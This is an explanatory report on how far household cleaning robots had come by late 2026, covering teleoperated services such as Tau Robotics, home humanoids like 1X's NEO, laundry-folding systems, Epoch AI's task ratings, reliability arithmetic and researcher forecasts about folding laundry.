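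Robot vacuums have gained abilities over the years. The first Roombas moved more or less at random, while later models map the home. Manufacturers first sold mopping robots as separate machines, then combined mopping and vacuuming in one. They also added docks that empty the dust and wash the mop. In 2025 the Chinese company Roborock began selling a vacuum with a folding arm that can lift socks and light slippers out of the way.

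Moravec predicted roughly this order, with arms coming after floor cleaning. But it is a modest example of a narrow system taking on more tasks. The new jobs share the robot's map of the home, but each needed its own hardware and software, and learning to mop did not prepare a vacuum to pick up socks. After more than twenty years of development, the machines still work only at floor level.

The robots that now attempt the rest of a cleaner's job did not develop from robot vacuums. The one with the most paying customers is a humanoid that uses an ordinary vacuum cleaner.

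### Tau Robotics' cleaning visits

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, began sending humanoid robots to customers' homes in late July 2026. Frandino's Reuters report, *Can a humanoid robot clean your house*, describes this as a bet that humanoids can cope with cluttered, unpredictable homes where earlier automation struggled. Each robot is a modified G1 from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree and is worth about $55,000, according to Kurir's *Počelo je, snimci obilaze svet*, which retells a MarketWatch reporter's test. It is 1.32 metres tall, weighs about 35 kilograms, and wears rubber soles and pilates socks for grip, according to Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»*, which draws on the Reuters story.

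Tau initially charged $30 for a session of up to an hour with one robot, or $60 with two. After about a month, it had cleaned more than 50 flats, according to the Euronews report *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (Min, 2026). By early November, it had completed a couple of hundred cleanings.

The robots vacuum, mop, wipe surfaces, clear clutter and take out rubbish, and they can move chairs and small tables to clean around them. With an operator's help, they also do most of the harder jobs in an ordinary clean. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* lists jobs Tau refuses, including outdoor work, anything that needs a ladder, and anything involving medication or cash. An adult must stay home for the whole visit.

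| Job | Operator's part, according to Newsit | What customers and testers found |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuuming and mopping | Not listed as needing one | Went fairly well in MarketWatch's test |
| Wiping surfaces | Not listed as needing one | One customer, Garvit Gupta, thought the robot did quite well |
| Toilet and bath | Needed | Gupta found the bath less well done; another customer was satisfied with the bathroom |
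| Making the bed | Needed | Done for a customer who hired the robot in August |
| Loading the dishwasher | Needed | Robots had trouble gripping and placing things, above all cutlery |

The customer who hired the robot in August told USA Today that it was slower than a human cleaner but did good work, and that she did not have to clean again afterwards. Reports like hers are encouraging, but they come from people who joined a waiting list for a novelty. Min quotes a customer who found the robot's stumbling almost endearing, "a little bit like watching a child". She probably judged the robot more leniently than she would have judged a human cleaner.

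A reporter from MIT Technology Review, who booked a $30 visit without at first identifying as a journalist, had a worse start. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) summarises the reporter's account, which appeared on 6 November under the title *I watched a humanoid robot clean my apartment*. On the first visit, the robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau's co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl blamed heat, which she said had shut down the remote operator's equipment. The company waived the charge and offered another visit, which went more smoothly, although the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. The reporter described the robots as thorough but slow.

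Tau agrees that its robots are not yet as fast or as capable as a human cleaner, but nobody seems to have timed both on the same flat. Newsit gives the average rate for a human cleaner in San Francisco as $85 an hour, so a robot at $30 an hour is cheaper for the same amount of cleaning only if it works at more than about 35 per cent of a person's speed. Epoch AI finds that autonomous robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. At the fast end of that range, a robot would cost $90 for the cleaning a person does for $85.

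A weekly visit with two robots now costs $60, the same per robot as before, but a one-off visit costs $100. If the one-off visit still lasts an hour, that is more than the average human cleaner charges for the same time.

### How much the operator does

An off-site operator wears virtual-reality goggles that show the view from the robot's cameras. For jobs such as making beds and folding laundry, the operator performs the motions, and sensors transmit them for the robot to copy. Each robot has its own operator for the whole visit, according to Tau's website, as quoted in KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* (2026).

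Tau's software does some of this work, but accounts differ on how much. Alexander Koch, the chief executive, told KTVU that a human operator and AI jointly control each humanoid. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes technicians who supervise the AI and step in when it gets stuck, which suggests that the robot is mostly autonomous. But in the same article, Koch says that the robot does not know how to walk upstairs or where to vacuum, and that humans mostly direct this.

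By November, Weinzierl was saying that the robot could vacuum and mop without human help. That may be progress since August, but the two founders may also mean different things by "help", since a robot could push the vacuum cleaner while a person chose where to clean next. Early in its training, Tau's robot did not always cover a floor systematically and could miss the parts behind or under tables and chairs. Disc-shaped robot vacuums have planned their own routes for years, so if Tau's robot can now do the same, it matches a much cheaper machine on that one job.

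A count of interventions for each job and each visit would show which description is right. It would also help in assessing Tau's rival Gatsby, another San Francisco cleaning service. Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* reports that Gatsby's humanoid worked alone for about three hours in its first paying customer's flat. "Alone" could mean that nobody was controlling the robot, or only that nobody else was in the flat. The second meaning is more likely, because Gatsby's founder, Frishberg, describes the ability to operate autonomously in a real home as part of a platform the company is still building.

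### What a clean home shows when a person is in control

If a flat is clean after one of Tau's visits, the hardware was good enough, at least for that flat and at that speed. The clean flat is almost no evidence of what the AI can do, because the AI only needs to keep the robot upright while the operator notices the hair in the bath, picks the brush, remembers which rooms are finished and decides when to stop.

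Tau's results cover most of the jobs in the routine clean described earlier, including scrubbing a toilet, which few autonomous robots have tried. For those jobs, weak or clumsy hardware is no longer the main reason robot cleaners are lacking. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the best robot hands now match or surpass human dexterity, although Tau's robot uses simple 3D-printed claws.

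A failure under teleoperation is harder to interpret than a success. When a robot knocks over a bottle, the cause may be its arm, or the operator may have been unable to see the bottle or feel the arm touch it. If Weinzierl's explanation is correct, the first visit to the MIT Technology Review reporter went wrong because of the operator's equipment, a problem that a robot with its own AI on board would not have had.

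Robots can fold laundry much more slowly when a person controls them. In MarketWatch's test, one of Tau's teleoperated robots took about four minutes to fold a towel. Figure's humanoid, working autonomously, folded four towels in a little over five minutes. The comparison is rough because the two robots have different hands, but it is consistent with the BEHAVIOR contest, where successful robots finished faster than the people who had demonstrated the tasks by teleoperation. A robot's performance under teleoperation is therefore a minimum for what its hardware can do, and good software might get more out of the same machine.

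Where the hardware has been good enough, it has been so only on short visits. As Hindustan Times points out, making a robot that can do a task once is much easier than making one that can do it hundreds of times a day for years. A couple of hundred cleanings, with someone ready to make the robot lie down on the floor if anything goes wrong, can't show how well the joints will last.

The arrangement is also expensive. At $30 a session, a $55,000 robot would need more than 1,800 sessions to earn back its price, not counting operators, transport or repairs. The Gadgeteer (2026) doubts that Tau can hold its price when every visit takes an hour of an operator's time. The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell by 72 per cent between 2023 and 2025, to about 166,000 yuan, but cheaper robots would reduce only part of the expense because they need just as much operator time.

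### NEO and Isaac

Two other companies offer robots that stay in the customer's home, and both rely on remote help in a more limited way than Tau.

The company 1X, which has Norwegian roots and a factory in California, opened pre-orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025. NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription, with a refundable $200 deposit, according to Market Business News. The robot is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and has a soft body in a knitted suit.

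SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that in one of the first press trials, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. A person in a virtual-reality headset controlled all of these movements. Fortune (2025) also reports that NEO did none of the tasks in a Wall Street Journal test by itself. According to The Jerusalem Post, the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee found only two jobs that 1X had shown the robot doing fully autonomously: opening the door to guests and taking away a plastic cup. He objected that 1X was taking customers' money while promising more than the robot could do.

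1X intends NEO to work by itself most of the time, on a schedule the owner sets by voice or in an app. The company lists folding laundry, straightening shelves and tidying up as jobs for the robot, but says the first owners will get only basic autonomy. It has disabled cooking at the start. For a job the robot doesn't know, the owner can book a session in Expert Mode, in which a 1X employee in the United States takes control once the owner has let them in by voice or by phone. Lights around the robot's ears change colour while a person is connected. Owners can also put on a headset and steer the robot themselves.

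This arrangement could cost much less than Tau's if owners book few sessions. 1X expects the robot to learn from each session and need less help with a similar job next time. If that works, expert sessions per household should fall from month to month, which would be much better evidence of progress than another video.

NEO's hands have improved since its launch. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes tendon-driven fingers, like a human hand's, with touch sensors, force control and water resistance. These should help with wet dishes, which need a careful grip. Vargas still concludes that NEO needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

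1X promised to start delivering NEO in the US in 2026 and in other markets from 2027. In November 2026 its factory was making robots, but SMARTmania still wrote about the first owners in the future tense. The evidence on NEO then came from demonstrations and the company's own descriptions, and none came from a household that had lived with one for a month.

Weave Robotics started with a similar ambition but then offered a much narrower product. Y Combinator, which invested in the start-up, says in its profile *Weave Robotics* that a robot called Isaac will autonomously tidy, fold laundry and look after the home while its owner is away, with the first 30 shipping in autumn 2025. Isaac 0, which Weave later put on pre-order, stands on a fixed base and folds laundry. New Atlas reports that it needs a space of about 1.8 by 1.5 metres and that a remote person takes over to make sure the last stage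 of each fold is neat.

Weave says its Isaac robots have folded thousands of pounds of clothing, and BBC's *Eggie, Neo, Isaac and Memo are domestic robots* reports that seven of them are in San Francisco, gathering data as they fold. An Isaac took 90 seconds to fold a T-shirt. The robot apparently does most of the fold and a remote helper corrects the end of it, so the helper does much less than Tau's operator. Weave was able to reduce the help this far partly because Isaac doesn't have to walk, climb stairs or do any other chore.

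### What customers' homes add to the training data

All three companies also get training data from the work. Tau says its video "is not a byproduct of the cleaning", and uses the footage to train the models that it hopes will replace the operators. Teleoperated visits suit this purpose because they can produce the kind of recording that robot models already learn from.

The amount of data is still small. A couple of hundred one-hour visits would yield at most about 400 hours of recordings, even with two robots at each. That is similar to the amount of mobile-robot housework data that Physical Intelligence used for π0.5. Tau wants to reach 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027. At one robot-hour per cleaning, a year at that rate would yield 52,000 hours, about as much as Figure adds to its collection of human recordings in a day. An hour of data from a robot's own cameras and joints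 is surely more useful than an hour of human video, but it would have to be hundreds of times more useful for Tau to keep pace with Figure.

Privacy protections further reduce the data, especially from bedrooms and bathrooms. Tau's robots enter those rooms only if the customer chooses this when booking, and customers can put any other room or object off limits. They can also have their footage deleted, although Tau cannot remove its effect from a model already trained on it. Tau disables the microphones, so the recordings contain no spoken requests, and the company would need another source of them to teach a robot to follow them.

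1X blurs people in the operator's view, lets owners bar the robot from rooms, and makes data sharing optional. But its founder, Bernt Børnich, describes a social contract in which people who buy a NEO robot in 2026 provide data from their homes. A robot barred from the bathroom can't clean it or learn how to clean it. If many owners bar the robot from their bathrooms, 1X will have the fewest recordings of one of the hardest parts of housecleaning.

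### Towels by the thousand

DYNA Robotics has stronger evidence of reliable autonomous work than any of these companies, though for a much simpler job. According to Epoch AI, DYNA's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99 per cent passed the quality check. In an earlier test, the company's DYNA-1 model folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without a break, with a 99.4 per cent success rate and no human intervention.

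DYNA says the robot worked at roughly 60 per cent of a person's speed in that test. It folded 850 napkins in 24 hours, or one every 102 seconds, which would mean that a person needs about a minute per napkin. That is slow for a simple fold, so either the fold was elaborate or DYNA compared the robot with a slow human pace.

The towel figure measures something slightly different from the napkin figure. It counts towels of acceptable quality, and doesn't show how often somebody had to free the robot or hand it a dropped towel. It also implies about 2,000 rejected towels, or some 22 a day. A laundry can handle that easily, because the towels are checked anyway and staff can refold the bad ones.

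Such reliability is possible because the work is uniform. Commercial towels and napkins are nearly identical, and they are brought to the robot, so it doesn't have to find them or decide where they belong. Figure's humanoid succeeded in only 62 per cent of trials with unfamiliar towels in unfamiliar homes. Household laundry also includes odd socks, inside-out sleeves and clothes that someone meant to wear again.

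DYNA's robots have started to fold less uniform items. A later version of the company's model folds shirts of various fabrics and sizes at about 40 an hour. DYNA has also shown its robots folding in an office lobby, a car park and an exhibition hall, and handling clothes that were new to them. This is one of the clearer cases of a narrow commercial system taking on less orderly work. So far, however, the new work is all folding, and the robots have folded shirts only in demonstrations. Their paid work is still folding towels and napkins.

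### Robots in offices

Offices are less orderly than laundries but more orderly than family homes. Loki Robotics says its one-armed robot has worked eight-hour cleaning shifts on campuses and in company buildings for more than six months, but that a person had to operate it remotely in many unusual situations. Epoch AI found little public data on the robot's performance, and estimates that it takes rubbish out at about a tenth of a person's speed.

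Alphabet, Google's parent company, tried a more ambitious version of this several years earlier with its Everyday Robots project. Brøndmo (2021), who led the project, reported in *Everyday robots are (slowly) leaving the lab* that more than 100 prototypes were working autonomously around the company's offices. They sorted rubbish, wiped café tables with a squeegee, opened meeting-room doors and pushed in chairs. The project had no paying customers, since Alphabet was in effect its own client and could study the same buildings for as long as it liked.

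The project's aim was close to the widening view. Brøndmo wanted robots to apply what they learned from one task to another, without engineers rebuilding the machine or writing a lot of new code. In 2016, learning a simple grasp took the equivalent of four months of practice by one robot, and the grasp worked 75 per cent of the time. By 2021, with most of the practice moved into simulation, a robot could learn to open doors with less than a day of real-world training and succeed 90 per cent of the time. The team then built on this work to teach the robots to straighten chairs.

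A 90 per cent success rate at doors is good for research but inconvenient in a workplace, where a robot checking twenty meeting rooms would fail at two of them on average. Brøndmo wrote that the team was still making sure the robots did not get stuck in the corridor.

Everyday Robots never became a business. Alphabet closed it as a separate unit in early 2023 while cutting costs, and moved some of its staff and technology into Google's research groups. By then, its robots had recorded about 130,000 demonstrations of tasks such as picking up cans and opening drawers. Google's researchers used these to train RT-1 and then, in 2023, RT-2. They introduced the term "vision-language-action model" to describe RT-2.

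## Task-by-task comparison with a human cleaner

Trials, contests and paying customers have tested different chores by different standards, so their results can't be combined to show how much of a cleaner's job robots can do. Rivière and Denain rated chores on a single scale in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI published on 10 February 2026. It covers 14 tasks, six of them in the home.

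### Epoch AI's method and ratings

Rivière and Denain defined each task, gathered evidence from papers, company films and commercial use, and judged whichever robot did the task best. Besides reliability, speed and cost, they considered whether it coped with new places and objects. They left out robots under human control. Each task then went into one of five categories:

- **Early research stage:** robots have shown only fragments of the task.
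- **Significant limits in lab:** robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints.
- **Validated in lab:** robots have shown most of the necessary abilities in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability.
- **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task in the real world, but in few places or within a narrow scope.
- **Production deployment:** robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value and acceptable safety and quality.

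No household task rose above "validated in lab". The table gives the position in February 2026.

| Task | Rating | Success rate | Speed | Transfer | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | Validated in lab | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | Towels about 5 times slower than a person, jeans at least 10 times | 50 new items in a new home | Paid work on the full range of clothes |
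| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | None for the whole task | Slow, with some films sped up 10 times | New homes and new objects | Reliable success at the first attempt |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | None for the whole task | From about 40% slower to more than 4 times slower | Some wiping and storing in new homes | One robot that can do the dishes, put things away and wipe surfaces |
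| Taking out rubbish | Significant limits in lab | None | About 10 times slower | None | Taking the bag out of an indoor bin and closing it |
| Watering plants | Significant limits in lab | None | Up to 2 times slower | None | Pouring without spilling or soaking the leaves |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | Unclear | A sandwich took 2.5 times as long | None | Complete recipes, and learning new ones from a few examples |

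The ratings are for different robots. Physical Intelligence's arms folded the T-shirts, Figure's humanoid loaded the dishwasher, and Loki's one-armed machine carried the rubbish. A household would have needed several robots to get all six jobs done at the rated standard.

The evidence for the two "validated" tasks, laundry and tidying, also differed. Laundry was supported by quantitative results and by DYNA's commercial towel folding. Tidying had almost no quantitative results, but Rivière and Denain rated it "validated" because π0.5 had performed every part of the job in homes outside its training data, although it often failed on the first try. That is good evidence of breadth and transfer, but not of the "reasonable reliability" in the category's definition.

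The definitions are fairly lenient too. The laundry task excludes anything that needs unbuttoning first and allows the robot to take ten times as long as a person. The robot took about twenty times as long with an inside-out T-shirt, which exceeded even that limit.

### What changed later in 2026

Results from later in the year strengthened some of the evidence but don't clearly move any task into another category.

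Laundry improved most. *RoboFolDeX* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a robot that takes a garment from a basket, flattens it, folds it and stacks it. In 30 attempts each at shirts, skirts, trousers and towels, a single model succeeded 95 per cent of the time and averaged just under two minutes per item. The model had succeeded 81 per cent of the time when trained only on expert demonstrations. Most of the improvement came from adding recordings of people stepping in when the robot went wrong and showing it how to recover. Success with trousers rose from 63 to 100 per cent.

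All of this took place under a standard procedure at the researchers' own test facility, so "validated in lab" still seems right. Helix 2.5 did much worse with towels in unfamiliar homes the same month.

The folding study gives less support to the widening view. Before the recovery recordings, separate specialist models for each garment averaged 82.5 per cent, slightly more than the single model. The single model did better than the specialist on towels (77 per cent against 50) but worse on trousers (63 against 80). In preliminary experiments, Liu and colleagues also mixed in tasks with rigid objects, or data from other robots. The tasks interfered with one another, and models often forgot an old task after learning a new one. In Toyota's trials, broad practice made a new task easier to learn, but it can apparently also make a robot worse at tasks it already does, depending on how engineers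 combine the data.

Helix 2.5 supplied the counts for tidying that the February review lacked. They confirm the transfer, but a success rate of only 40 per cent in living-room trials is hard to call reasonable reliability. Announcements are weak grounds for moving tidying up to "pilot deployment".

Fast Company's *China is deploying the first home cleaning humanoid robot butlers* reports that GigaAI, a Chinese start-up, planned to put 100 of its wheeled robots in employees' homes at the end of May, but the article gives no success rates. Mark Rolston, who designed a humanoid for the company Apptronik, told the magazine that a humanoid might enter some homes in 2026 but "won't get anything done".

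GigaAI's demonstrations also include chopping vegetables and frying eggs. In the cooking demonstrations that Rivière and Denain reviewed, people had done the chopping beforehand, so a robot that chops fills one gap. Their definition also requires the robot to cook whole recipes and learn new ones, which a demonstration of single skills can't show.

Tau's robots take out rubbish, but they don't meet the review's criteria because an operator shares control. No robot has yet done all three parts of the kitchen job by itself.

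*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which came out in November, is the broadest check on transfer. It tested eight AI models at 124 real sites, including homes, offices and food courts, between 17 September and 28 October. Staff made up tasks from the objects at each site, and the models had not been trained on those tasks. No model succeeded in more than 13 per cent of its attempts in any of six categories, such as handling cloth or using tools. Across all models, the success rate fell from 31 per cent on the tasks that staff rated easiest to 0.4 per cent on the hardest.

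Training on the specific task made a large difference on a two-armed robot. After 100 demonstrations recorded at the test site, π0.5 used a dustpan and brush successfully in all 25 trials. But no model completed any of the five tasks tested on a humanoid, even after such training. These results support Rivière and Denain's warning not to assume transfer unless someone has shown it.

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* reports a similar figure: robots succeed in only 12 per cent of real household tasks. This figure closely matches the completion rate of the 2025 BEHAVIOR winner, so it may well come from simulated homes. If so, the 2026 winner has far exceeded it.

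### Bathrooms, mopping and whole cleans

The February review has no bathroom task, and its definition of tidying excludes sweeping and mopping. It also has no task that covers a complete cleaning job, from entering the home to taking out the last bin bag.

The best evidence on bathrooms comes from a test of cleaning a single mark off a toilet seat. *Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (Schreiber, Burdiek and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot built for about €3,200 and several models trained on 250 demonstrations. The robot had to fetch a soapy sponge, scrub off a line of black food colouring with the rough side, turn the sponge over, wipe the seat with the soft side and put the sponge away.

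In November 2026 they reported that the best model removed the mark completely in 12 of 20 trials (60 per cent). Ignoring traces the cameras could barely see raised this to 70 per cent, and letting a person reposition the robot once raised it to 90 per cent. With only 20 trials, the true rate of complete removal could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent.

The toilet, sponge and lighting never changed, and the smudge was always on the front two-thirds of the seat. The robot did not have to clean the bowl, the base or the floor behind the toilet. A robot with better arms might do better, but on this evidence a bathroom task would belong under "significant limits in lab".

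The toilet robot's usual failures were getting stuck under the seat and not moving on to the next stage. More memory might help, since these models normally choose movements from the current pictures alone. When Schreiber and colleagues gave π0.5 six seconds of visual memory, its success rate fell from 25 to 10 per cent, but they had no pretrained version of the memory component, so the drop may be due more to the training than to the memory.

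Disc-shaped robots already mop open floors commercially and would presumably earn the top rating for it. Using an ordinary mop is harder. In *ω-0* (August 2026), a humanoid has to mop black stains off a floor, and can score two points out of three without removing them all. *AnyUser* (April 2026) describes a two-armed robot that mops with custom tools in its grippers.

The evidence on whether a robot can do a whole clean comes mostly from a company's own claims. According to R&D World's *UniX AI’s new robot can tackle your household chores*, UniX AI said in April 2026 that its wheeled Panther robot had made beds, prepared breakfast, cleaned and put things away in continuous runs through real, unmodified homes. The company published a film but no count of successes, failures or interventions.

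Researchers have started to design tests of whether a robot can work out for itself what needs cleaning. *RobotAgentBench* (October 2026) includes a scenario in which a robot has to tidy a room without a list of tasks, so it must explore, notice what needs doing and choose a sensible order. Grid Robotics' *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) similarly distinguishes between completing a task, coordinating a workflow and filling a standing role. Most of the evidence on household robots concerns single tasks, while a cleaner's visit is a workflow and a weekly cleaner has a standing role.

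The gap also affects how much money a robot would save. Rivière and Denain calculate that a $20,000 robot would pay for itself in around two years by replacing weekly $175 visits from a cleaner. If the owner still has to hire someone for the bathroom, the saving could be much smaller.

### Why navigation and warehouse picking came first

Robots already deliver meals, inspect underwater cables and pick goods in warehouses. Rivière and Denain's explanation is that autonomy works where the surroundings are controlled or forgiving.

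Navigation tolerates larger errors than handling objects does. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course without trouble, but the same error when it reaches for a glass makes it miss or break the glass. A robot crossing a room mostly avoids contact, so it doesn't have to judge how hard to press. Navigation skills learned in simulation also carry over better to real robots. This is why robots can work on the seabed, even though it isn't set up for them. The widening view usually ranks tasks by how orderly they are, but the consequences of a small error seem to matter just as much.

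Warehouse robots work in controlled conditions. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that stores and retrieves items, handles objects ranging from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed. It works in an area without people, with shelving that stays the same, and signals for help with items it can't manage. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems are more than 99 per cent reliable. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads heavy boxes, needs an employee to bring it to the right container.

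Vulcan's tasks are also largely independent of each other. If it fails to pick up one book, it can still pick up the next, but a household robot that fails to clear the floor can't vacuum it properly afterwards.

Conditions in a home change, and a robot's mistakes can cause damage. Owners buy different pans or a new duvet and don't want to retrain the robot each time. Many household objects are soft, wet or breakable. The Business Times cites a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who thinks home robots may need more dexterity and sensitivity than factory machines.

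### The OECD's levels for physical abilities

The OECD rates abilities instead of tasks. Its AI Capability Indicators compare machines with people on nine scales, each with five levels, with level 5 roughly equal to human ability. Párraga Pérez (2025), in *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*, describes them as five years' work by more than 50 contributors. According to the OECD, a level covers what systems can do accurately and consistently, so a film of a robot succeeding once isn't enough evidence for a rating.

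Four of the scales use household examples. The levels reached are those the OECD gave in June 2025.

| Scale | Level reached | Household examples and their levels |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 2 | Putting toy blocks from a table into a container (2), setting a table (3), unloading a dishwasher (4) |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Robot vacuums (1), home-assistance robots for people with disabilities (5) |
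| Vision | 3 | Robots doing varied kitchen tasks (4) |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Performing household tasks (4) |

Housecleaning seems to need about level 4 on most of these scales, which would put robots in mid-2025 one or two levels short. The manipulation rating now looks slightly out of date, because robots have improved at particular jobs, though they are not yet consistent across them. A robot that folds 95 per cent of a mixed pile of laundry exceeds the level 2 description, at least for cloth. But Helix 2.5 failed most of its trials at putting away toys, a job close to the OECD's level 2 example.

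### How small failures add up

Rivière and Denain suggest that a robot more than 90 per cent reliable at laundry and cleaning could find a large market. The best folding robots seem close to that level, but a cleaner does several tasks in one visit. If each of the seven tasks in a routine clean had a 90 per cent chance of success, independent of the others, the robot would complete all seven on only 48 per cent of visits.

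Breaking the visit into smaller steps makes the problem clearer. Suppose it has 30 steps, such as emptying the dish rack or wiping the hob, and the robot succeeds at each one 95 per cent of the time:

0.95³⁰ = 0.21

The robot has a 21 per cent chance of a faultless clean. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, it would have to succeed at about 99.65 per cent of steps, or fail at roughly one in 285.

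The robot can do much better if it notices and repairs its failures. If it repairs nine in ten, 0.5 per cent of steps end in an unrepaired failure, and the chance of a faultless clean over 30 steps rises to 0.995³⁰, or 86 per cent. The table shows how repairs change the result.

| Success at each step | No repairs | Six failures in ten repaired | Nine failures in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 29% | 74% |
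| 95% | 21% | 55% | 86% |
| 99% | 74% | 89% | 97% |
| 99.65% | 90% | 96% | 99% |

A robot that succeeds at 95 per cent of steps and recovers from 90 per cent of its failures does almost as well as one that succeeds at 99 per cent and recovers from 60 per cent of its failures. Engineers may find it easier to teach a robot to recover from errors than to eliminate the last few.

In *CoTacWAM* (November 2026), a study of a robot with cameras and touch sensing, retries raised success at an insertion task from 50 to 80 per cent, so the robot repaired six in ten failures. At wiping, success rose from 80 to 100 per cent. *FoldNet++* (September 2026) reports that a T-shirt-folding robot can usually recover if it has enough time. Repairing nine in ten failures is therefore plausible for some steps, though nobody has shown it for a whole clean.

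Recognising failure is a separate skill from doing the task. In Anthropic's tests, newer language models were better at recognising when a robot's next action would fail. But a supervisor can also cause failures by interrupting good actions, and a robot supervised by a language model still did worse overall than the same robot unsupervised, except on tasks it could not do alone.

The arithmetic assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, but in a real home failures often cluster. In *ProgVLA* (May 2026), 10 of a robot's 32 failures happened because another object was in the way. That kind of failure would recur in a cluttered kitchen but might never happen in a bare one.

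When failures cluster in certain homes, faultless cleans are more common for the same average success rate per step. Suppose a robot succeeds at 99.9 per cent of steps in half of all homes and 90.1 per cent in the other half. Its average is still 95 per cent, but its chance of a faultless clean is 51 per cent, compared with 21 per cent if it had the same success rate in every home. Owners of the easy homes would get a faultless clean on 97 per cent of visits, and owners of the difficult ones on 4 per cent. Reviews of such a robot would be hard to interpret without knowing which kind of home the reviewer had.

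One failure can also cause others. If the toilet-cleaning robot drops its sponge, it can't do any of the later stages. Repairs may also fail for the same reason as the first attempt. When people moved the stuck robot to a better position, the best model often went on to finish, but π0.5 usually got stuck in the same place again and finished none of the trials in which it was helped. Some failures can't be repaired, such as smashing a glass or throwing out a manuscript with the rubbish.

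Thirty steps is an assumption made for convenience. Figure's dishwasher film alone contains 61 actions. If a full clean took 300 actions of that size, a robot would need to succeed at each one 99.965 per cent of the time to have a 90 per cent chance of getting them all right. But human cleaners also miss things, so the working test compares the robot with a person in the same home.

### When slowness matters

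Rivière and Denain estimate that household robots are two to ten times slower than people. A clean that takes a person three hours would therefore take a robot between six and 30 hours, or 15 at a fifth of human speed. They consider speed a lesser obstacle than transfer.

Slowness is usually not a problem for a robot that lives in the home. Fifteen hours of housework spread over a week is a little more than two hours a day, and the owner can be at work or asleep for much of it. Folding laundry is especially easy to leave to a slow robot, because a half-finished pile does no harm.

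Other jobs are time-sensitive. The family needs clean plates by dinner, a wet bathroom floor is a hazard for as long as the mopping lasts, and cooking has even tighter deadlines. A 15-hour clean of an occupied home may also never quite finish, because people dirty the kitchen again after the robot has wiped it.

Slowness also matters more when the robot visits. A machine that takes 15 hours per home can serve only one home a day, and if an operator has to stay connected, the cleaning firm pays for 15 hours of labour to replace three. The working test allows only the time a paid cleaner would need, so this robot would fail it however well it cleaned.

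Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can make up for slow work by working 20 hours a day. At a fifth of human speed, it would do four hours of a person's work in that time, or half an eight-hour shift. To match the full shift, it could be at most 2.5 times slower than a person, and it would need time to recharge. Retries also take up some of those hours, so a robot that becomes more reliable by trying again may become slower.

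## Forecasts of when robots will do housework

The best-documented forecast about robots and chores comes from three surveys since 2016, in which the research group AI Impacts and its collaborators asked AI researchers when a machine would be able to "fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". By late 2026 robots could fold fairly well, but they were still much too slow to meet that standard.

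### Laundry in surveys of AI researchers

For the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 352 who replied, 30 answered the laundry question. Some gave the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and others gave the chance after fixed numbers of years. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers. The average of these curves reached 50 per cent after 5.6 years, or about the start of 2022.

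No robot seems to have met the standard by then or by late 2026. The research robot that folded 95 per cent of a mixed set of garments in September 2026 took just under two minutes per garment, and DYNA's robots need about 90 seconds for a shirt. A shop employee can fold a T-shirt in well under half a minute.

One missed date is weak evidence against the forecasters, because people who give something even odds by 2022 should expect it to take longer half the time. The question is also about when the task becomes feasible, which in the later rounds means that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, even if no such machine exists yet. But the forecast still looks too optimistic, because several well-funded companies have worked on folding laundry for years without matching a person's speed.

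Later survey rounds gave later dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reports a 2019 survey that asked about laundry. Sixteen people estimated the chance of success within fixed periods. The median estimate was 55 per cent within ten years and 92 per cent within 20, but the ten-year estimates ranged from 10 to 100 per cent. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) cautions that the 2019 survey reworded many questions, so comparisons with the other rounds are only rough.

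AI Impacts repeated the 2016 questions almost unchanged in 2022, and again in 2023 with 2,778 researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that each task in the 2023 round drew around 250 estimates. Respondents gave folding laundry at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, by late 2033. In a 2025 journal article covering both rounds, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found no significant change in the laundry forecast between 2022 and 2023. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had put the even-odds date less than six years away. That date had passed by the 2023 round, in which respondents gave a later one.

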